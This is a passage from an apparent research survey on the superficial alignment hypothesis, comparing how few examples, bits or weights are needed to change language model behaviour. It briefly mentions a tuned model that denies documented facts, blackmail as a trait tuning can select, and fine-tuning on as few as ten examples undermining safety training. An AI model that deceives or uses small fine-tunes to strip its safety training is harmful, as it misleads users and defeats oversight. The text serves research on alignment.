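The censorship experiment provides some of the best evidence for the hypothesis in this area. Qwen's 20,000 general responses contained almost nothing about China, so Llama can hardly have learned the content of its denials from them. The denials must have drawn on claims from Llama's pre-training data, which tuning made it more likely to repeat. This is close to Zhou and colleagues' account, in which tuning selects among kinds of writing the model has already learned. However, Conmy suspects that responses about politics in general may have contributed.

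Whether the result supports the style claim depends on how broadly one defines style. Denying a documented fact and blackmailing someone are not matters of format in any ordinary sense. A defender of the hypothesis can say that tuning selects a character, which includes how honest it is as well as its manners. This extension is reasonable, but it gives up the reassuring idea that tuning affects only the surface. The character that tuning selects may matter more for safety than anything the model learns about mathematics.

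A few examples can be enough to change a model's behaviour on a specific subject. A few hundred refusals made LLaMA much less likely to obey malicious instructions, and 660 honest answers, about 3% of the data, nearly eliminated Llama's denials. Small numbers of examples are less reliable for getting the behaviour right. LIMA missed implicit malice after 13 examples, and LLaMA refused harmless requests after 2,000. A trait that a few examples can suppress may also have come from many. Llama picked up its denials from thousands of responses on other subjects, and a developer who had not thought to ask about China would have had no reason to write the 660 prompts.

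## Measuring adaptation in bits instead of examples

Tuning examples range from short refusals to long reasoning traces, and a well-written prompt can change a model's behaviour with hardly any examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose measuring examples, prompts and changes to the weights in the same unit, the number of bits it takes to get a given model to a given score.

### The shortest program that reaches a score

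For a task T and a target score δ, they define the task's complexity as the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }.

The program has to contain everything it uses. To solve 90% of grade-school mathematics problems, it would have to interpret English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long.

The conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ), is the length of the shortest program that reaches the same score when it can also read the weights θ of a language model. The weights don't count towards the length. Such a program could be very short, because it may only have to load the model and pass it the question with a few instructions. The difference between the two complexities is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

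A model is (*b*, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ *b*, which means that a program of at most *b* bits can get the model to the score δ. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then that a pre-trained model can reach a high δ with a small *b* on many useful and complex tasks.

### Examples, weights and prompts as programs

No general procedure can compute these minimum lengths, but the length of any program that reaches the target is an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues build three kinds of program, which correspond to three common arguments for the hypothesis.

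| What the program stores | What it does before answering | Where it gave the best results |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed tuning examples | Unpacks them and fine-tunes the model | Medium lengths |
| A set of new weights | Adds them to the model | Longest programs |
| A compressed prompt | Places it before each question | Shortest programs |

The program's length is the size of the Python script plus the size of the stored data. Existing software libraries don't count toward it, and each stored weight normally adds 16 bits.

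The model compresses the examples by arithmetic coding. A token to which the model assigns probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10. If a worked solution has 100 tokens and the model assigns each a probability of 0.8, the solution takes 32 bits, compared with about 3,200 as plain text at four characters per token. The program can reverse the compression because it has the same model.

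For tuning data, the program decompresses one batch of examples, trains the model on it, and uses the updated model to decompress the next. Later examples therefore tend to take fewer bits, because the model gets better at predicting them. At an average of one bit per token, LIMA's 750,000 tokens would take 94 kilobytes, and the roughly 14 billion tokens of OpenThoughts3 would take 1.75 gigabytes.

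### From 545 bytes to 6 gigabytes

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B on GSM8K, English-to-French translation and IFEval. Without tuning, the models solved 2.6% to 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. With a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), Olmo 3 32B solved 72.2%. In translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4.

Most of this length is probably script. The shortest programs usually use prompt methods, whose script takes 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program does too, its compressed prompt takes only 654 bits, or 82 bytes. In that case, the choice of programming language and libraries affects the total more than the prompt does. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that changing the machine that runs the program shifts all complexities by at most a constant, but a constant of a few thousand bits is large compared with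 a 4,358-bit program.

Models needed much longer programs to reach their best scores. Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) to reach its best GSM8K score of 67.6%, and 25 million (3 megabytes) to reach its best IFEval score of 68.5%. Starting from random weights, the same methods reached at most 1.1% on GSM8K and 26.6% on IFEval, so pre-training made the higher scores possible.

SmolLM3's GSM8K score levelled off only when the program used to adapt it reached about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. That is close to 16 bits for each of the model's 3 billion weights, so the program is evidently a full copy of the tuned model. But the researchers put the tuning data at only about 30 million bits. A program that stored the data and repeated the training exactly should produce the same tuned model at less than a thousandth of the length. The 6.2 gigabytes are therefore a very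 loose upper bound on the program length needed to reach that score, and weak evidence that SmolLM3 had much to learn.

*BitDelta*, an earlier paper on compressing tuned models, stores the difference between a base model and its tuned version as about one bit per parameter. Although this is a small amount for each parameter, by the same accounting it would total 3 billion bits for SmolLM3, a hundred times the size of the tuning data.

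#### After post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then repeated the measurements on the post-trained models. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, hardly improved the scores further. The best scores were also higher, with SmolLM3's rising from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

Post-training may have added more than a kilobyte of information, because C(T_δ | θ) leaves out whatever the weights already contain. Post-training had changed the weights, so the model now contained information that the program previously had to supply. The researchers point out that the post-training data of both model families even included training material for GSM8K and IFEval. To separate this effect from a more general one, they also tested translation and a sentence-inference task.

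The comparison also seems to include the effect of mid-training, which came after the pre-trained checkpoints. For SmolLM3, mid-training used 3.2 trillion tokens, compared with 37.5 billion unique tokens for post-training. Testing a checkpoint taken between the two stages would show how much of the drop in complexity each caused.

### Does the score have to level off early?

Raghavendra and colleagues, whose power law for accuracy never levels off, take the hypothesis to predict that performance will stop improving after a few examples. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on post-training for the open model OLMoE, reads it similarly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the target score has to be set before measuring adaptation.

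Their results for Olmo 3 32B on GSM8K show that the program length needed depends heavily on the target accuracy. A program of 4,358 bits is enough for 70%. Reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, 275 times as many, and much longer programs did not improve substantially on that. They found no program that reached 85%. These results support the hypothesis if the target is 70%, but they support Raghavendra and colleagues' objection if it is 85%.

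In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert argues that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviours in the base model. He compares it to a Formula 1 season, in which a team starts with a new chassis and engine and then gains most of its speed from aerodynamics and other adjustments. Better post-training raised OLMoE's average score from 35 to 48 with most of its pre-training unchanged.

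This sounds like the superficial alignment hypothesis, but Lambert calls the hypothesis wrong. He accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its chat ratings, but says these gains do not always carry over to harder tasks. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can get a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and do better on many tests, which he does not consider superficial. He still thinks the reasoning is latent in the base model, because a few thousand problems with reinforcement learning achieve more than millions of supervised examples.

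Lambert therefore agrees with Vergara-Browne and colleagues on much of the substance. He objects to the lesson that small datasets are enough and to the word "superficial", which they use only for the length of a program. His account also covers more training than theirs because he counts mid-training as part of post-training, so abilities that come from trillions of tokens of selected text would count as "elicited". He acknowledges that post-training can teach new skills and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

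### Shallow changes and short ones

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) define "superficial" by where in the model a change takes place. A language model processes text through many layers, and a final output layer turns the result into a score for each possible next token. They count as superficial only what changing this output layer can achieve, because such a change can restyle the response without altering how the model relates tokens to each other.

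They started from the base versions of Llama 2 and trained only the output layer to imitate the probabilities of Meta's finished chat models. The table gives scores in per cent and the share of the chat model's gain that the new output layer recovered.

| Test and model | Base model | New output layer | Chat model | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 7B | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 | 53% |
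| GSM8K, 13B | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 | 62% |
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 34 | 66 | 68 | 94% |
| TruthfulQA, 13B | 23 | 55 | 71 | 67% |

On tests of toxic and harmful responses, the new output layer recovered the entire improvement. Tuning on LIMA's examples instead made both base models more harmful, raising the 7-billion-parameter model's harm score from 3.84 to 4.63, compared with 1.00 for the chat model. So a change can be superficial in this sense even if tuning on LIMA's small general-purpose set does not produce it.

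One GSM8K problem illustrates the limits of the new output layer. Toula buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices. With the new output layer, it calculated the three costs correctly ($204, $160 and $330) but added them up to $894. The chat model gave the right total, $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment also improves reasoning and the use of context, which they class as deeper knowledge.

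Chen and colleagues' definition of "superficial" rules out some very simple changes. A one-line prompt alters the computation in every layer, so it would count as deep however short it is. A new output layer would count as superficial, but it takes many bits to specify. In Llama 2 7B it has about 131 million weights, or 2.1 billion bits at 16 bits each. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues tuned only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B, the resulting programs were long and inaccurate compared with their other programs. They see no reason to restrict "superficial" to what a single linear layer can extract. Chen and colleagues' results show that much of the safety training in Llama 2's chat models acts on the choice of words, but the gap they found on GSM8K is weak evidence that the base model lacked the arithmetic ability.

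### Tiny changes to the weights

Several papers from 2026 study how few weights have to change. The table's sizes in bits are approximate and don't include the script.

| Change | Starting model | Size in bits | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 trained numbers | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 208 | GSM8K | 76 | 91 |
| 140 edited weights | Qwen3.5 0.8B | 6,400 | MATH-500 | 15.4 | 39.0 |
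| Under 4 million deleted weights | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 67 million | GSM8K | 60.3 | 83.6 |

#### Thirteen numbers

The first row comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method changes each weight matrix *W* to

*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *v*ᵤ*P*ᵤ)*V*ᵀ,

where *U*, Σ and *V* come from the strongest components of *W* itself and the matrices *P* are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers *v*, and many layers can share the same ones. Thirteen such numbers at 16 bits each take 26 bytes.

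Tuning 13 numbers with reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K to 91%, and tuning 120 raised it to 95%. With supervised fine-tuning, accuracy reached only 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model has to absorb under each method. A written solution contains many details that don't affect whether the answer is right, and supervised training weights every detail equally. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit. Their GSM8K run used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes, so the rewards contained at most 90,000 bits.

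The size of the gain is less certain. Morris and colleagues report a score of 76% before training in their main comparison, but 88.2% for the same model in a second comparison, which takes its baseline figures from another paper. With the higher baseline, the gain on GSM8K would be under four points. Harder tests leave more room for improvement. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the average rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 numbers and to 55.2 with full training, so 13 numbers achieved about two-thirds of the full gain.

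Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. This fits the hypothesis, but the starting model had already been through Alibaba's extensive post-training, so the result is about what remains to change in a finished assistant. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* is better evidence about pre-training because its baseline model had only been pre-trained. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters closed 95% of the gap between that baseline and a fully tuned model. At 16 bits each, 10,000 parameters take 20 kilobytes.

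#### Deleting weights

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, changed models only by setting some weights to zero. They used training to select which weights to delete from one part of each layer. With reinforcement learning, Llama 3 8B scored 83.6% on GSM8K after losing fewer than 0.05% of its weights, compared with 83.2% when training could change every weight. The method also matched full training on a 30-billion-parameter model but fell short on small ones. A 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 54.4% with deletion and 60.5% with full training.

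However, a change to only a few weights can still take many bits to describe. The program has to record which of nearly two billion candidate weights to delete, and the compressed list takes 8.4 megabytes, or at least 17 bits per deleted weight. The list is over twice the size Vergara-Browne and colleagues give for their whole mathematics data set, so by their measure, a program that stores the data and repeats the training could well be shorter.

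Lu and colleagues argue that deletion gives models new capabilities, because the changed models solved more problems within 128 attempts. The share of problems solved rose from 95.3% to 99.6% for Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, and from 74.0% to 80.1% for the base model Qwen2.5 7B on six mathematics benchmarks. This is evidence against the view that training only makes existing successes more frequent, but it isn't conclusive, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will still fail all 128 attempts about 77% of the time.

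#### Stopping a loop

A gain in accuracy can easily look like a gain in reasoning. In thinking mode, Qwen3.5 0.8B writes out its reasoning before answering, but it almost always gets stuck in a loop and runs out of tokens. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) trained small sets of weights on the model's own correct answers. Changing 140 well-chosen weights raised the model's MATH-500 score from 15.4% to 39.0% with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The unedited model scored 41.0% with thinking mode switched off.

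The edit therefore mainly stops the loops. Its size in bits is also far too high an upper bound on the information needed for this improvement. Recording the position and new value of 140 weights takes about 6,400 bits, but changing one setting takes hardly any and gives a slightly better score.

Syed also trained 1,398 randomly chosen weights, which gave 16.3%, compared with 42.9% for the same number chosen by how strongly the training signal affected them. With 139,750 weights, random positions worked about as well as chosen ones. Choosing the weights well therefore allows a smaller edit to be effective.

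Some of the gains come from more than helping the model stop. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had previously edited 131,072 weights of the same model by inspecting them, without ordinary training. With up to 32,768 tokens per answer, Syed measured 52.1% for that edit, 46.7% for a half-strength version of the 139,750-weight edit, and 62.2% for the two together. One plausible explanation is that Astra's edit improves the reasoning while the other helps the model stop when it has finished. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that edits itself. In several of the paper's examples, the unedited model had already found the right result but kept repeating a sentence until it ran out of tokens.

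### What the length of a program leaves out

Better compression could shorten many of these programs. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a small set of weights adapted to one kind of text lets a language model compress text written by language models twice as well. The added weights would count towards a program's length, so they would shorten the program only if the data set were large. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried storing a few weights alongside examples, but this did not improve on their best programs. They don't know whether this means those programs are close to the shortest possible.

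A program's length can also include bits that teach the model nothing general. Suppose a data set consists of 1,000 coin flips. Storing it takes about 1,000 bits, but no model can learn from it to predict the next flip. The measure that Donoway and colleagues propose, excess description length, subtracts this part:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) − *n* · L_test.

The sum is the total number of bits needed to encode the answers, with each answer *y*ᵢ encoded by the model just before training on it. L_test is the average number of bits the finished model needs to encode a new answer, and *n* is the number of examples. For the coin flips, both terms are about 1,000 bits, so the difference is close to zero. EDL measures what the model learned from the data that also applies to new examples, while task complexity measures what someone has to store to reproduce the result. However, EDL depends on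 the training method, so two ways of learning the same task can give different values.

Neither definition sets a limit below which a change counts as small, but comparing models can remove the need for one. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains a small random share of a model's parameters on some behaviour and divides the resulting score by the score from training all of them. It then does the same with control models of similar size that presumably lack the behaviour. If the first model learns the behaviour with far fewer trained parameters than the controls need, it probably had the behaviour already.

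A short program can also be hard to find. A compressed prompt of 654 bits is one of 2⁶⁵⁴ possible strings, and Morris and colleagues needed thousands of problems and many attempts to find their 13 numbers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program, not the data, computing or skill needed to find it. Once someone has found a 26-byte change, however, it is short enough to send in a text message to anyone with the same model.

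For safety, a short program may be more worrying than a long one. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples undermined a model's safety training. They restored 88% of the lost effect by attaching their modified output layer, so in this case a simple change also worked as a repair. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest judging the risk of releasing a model's weights by the information the model contains about a dangerous task, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ). If the difference is small, the release makes the task no easier. They can bound the second term from above by building programs, but they have no good way to estimate the first, which would require finding the shortest program that does the task without any pre-trained model.
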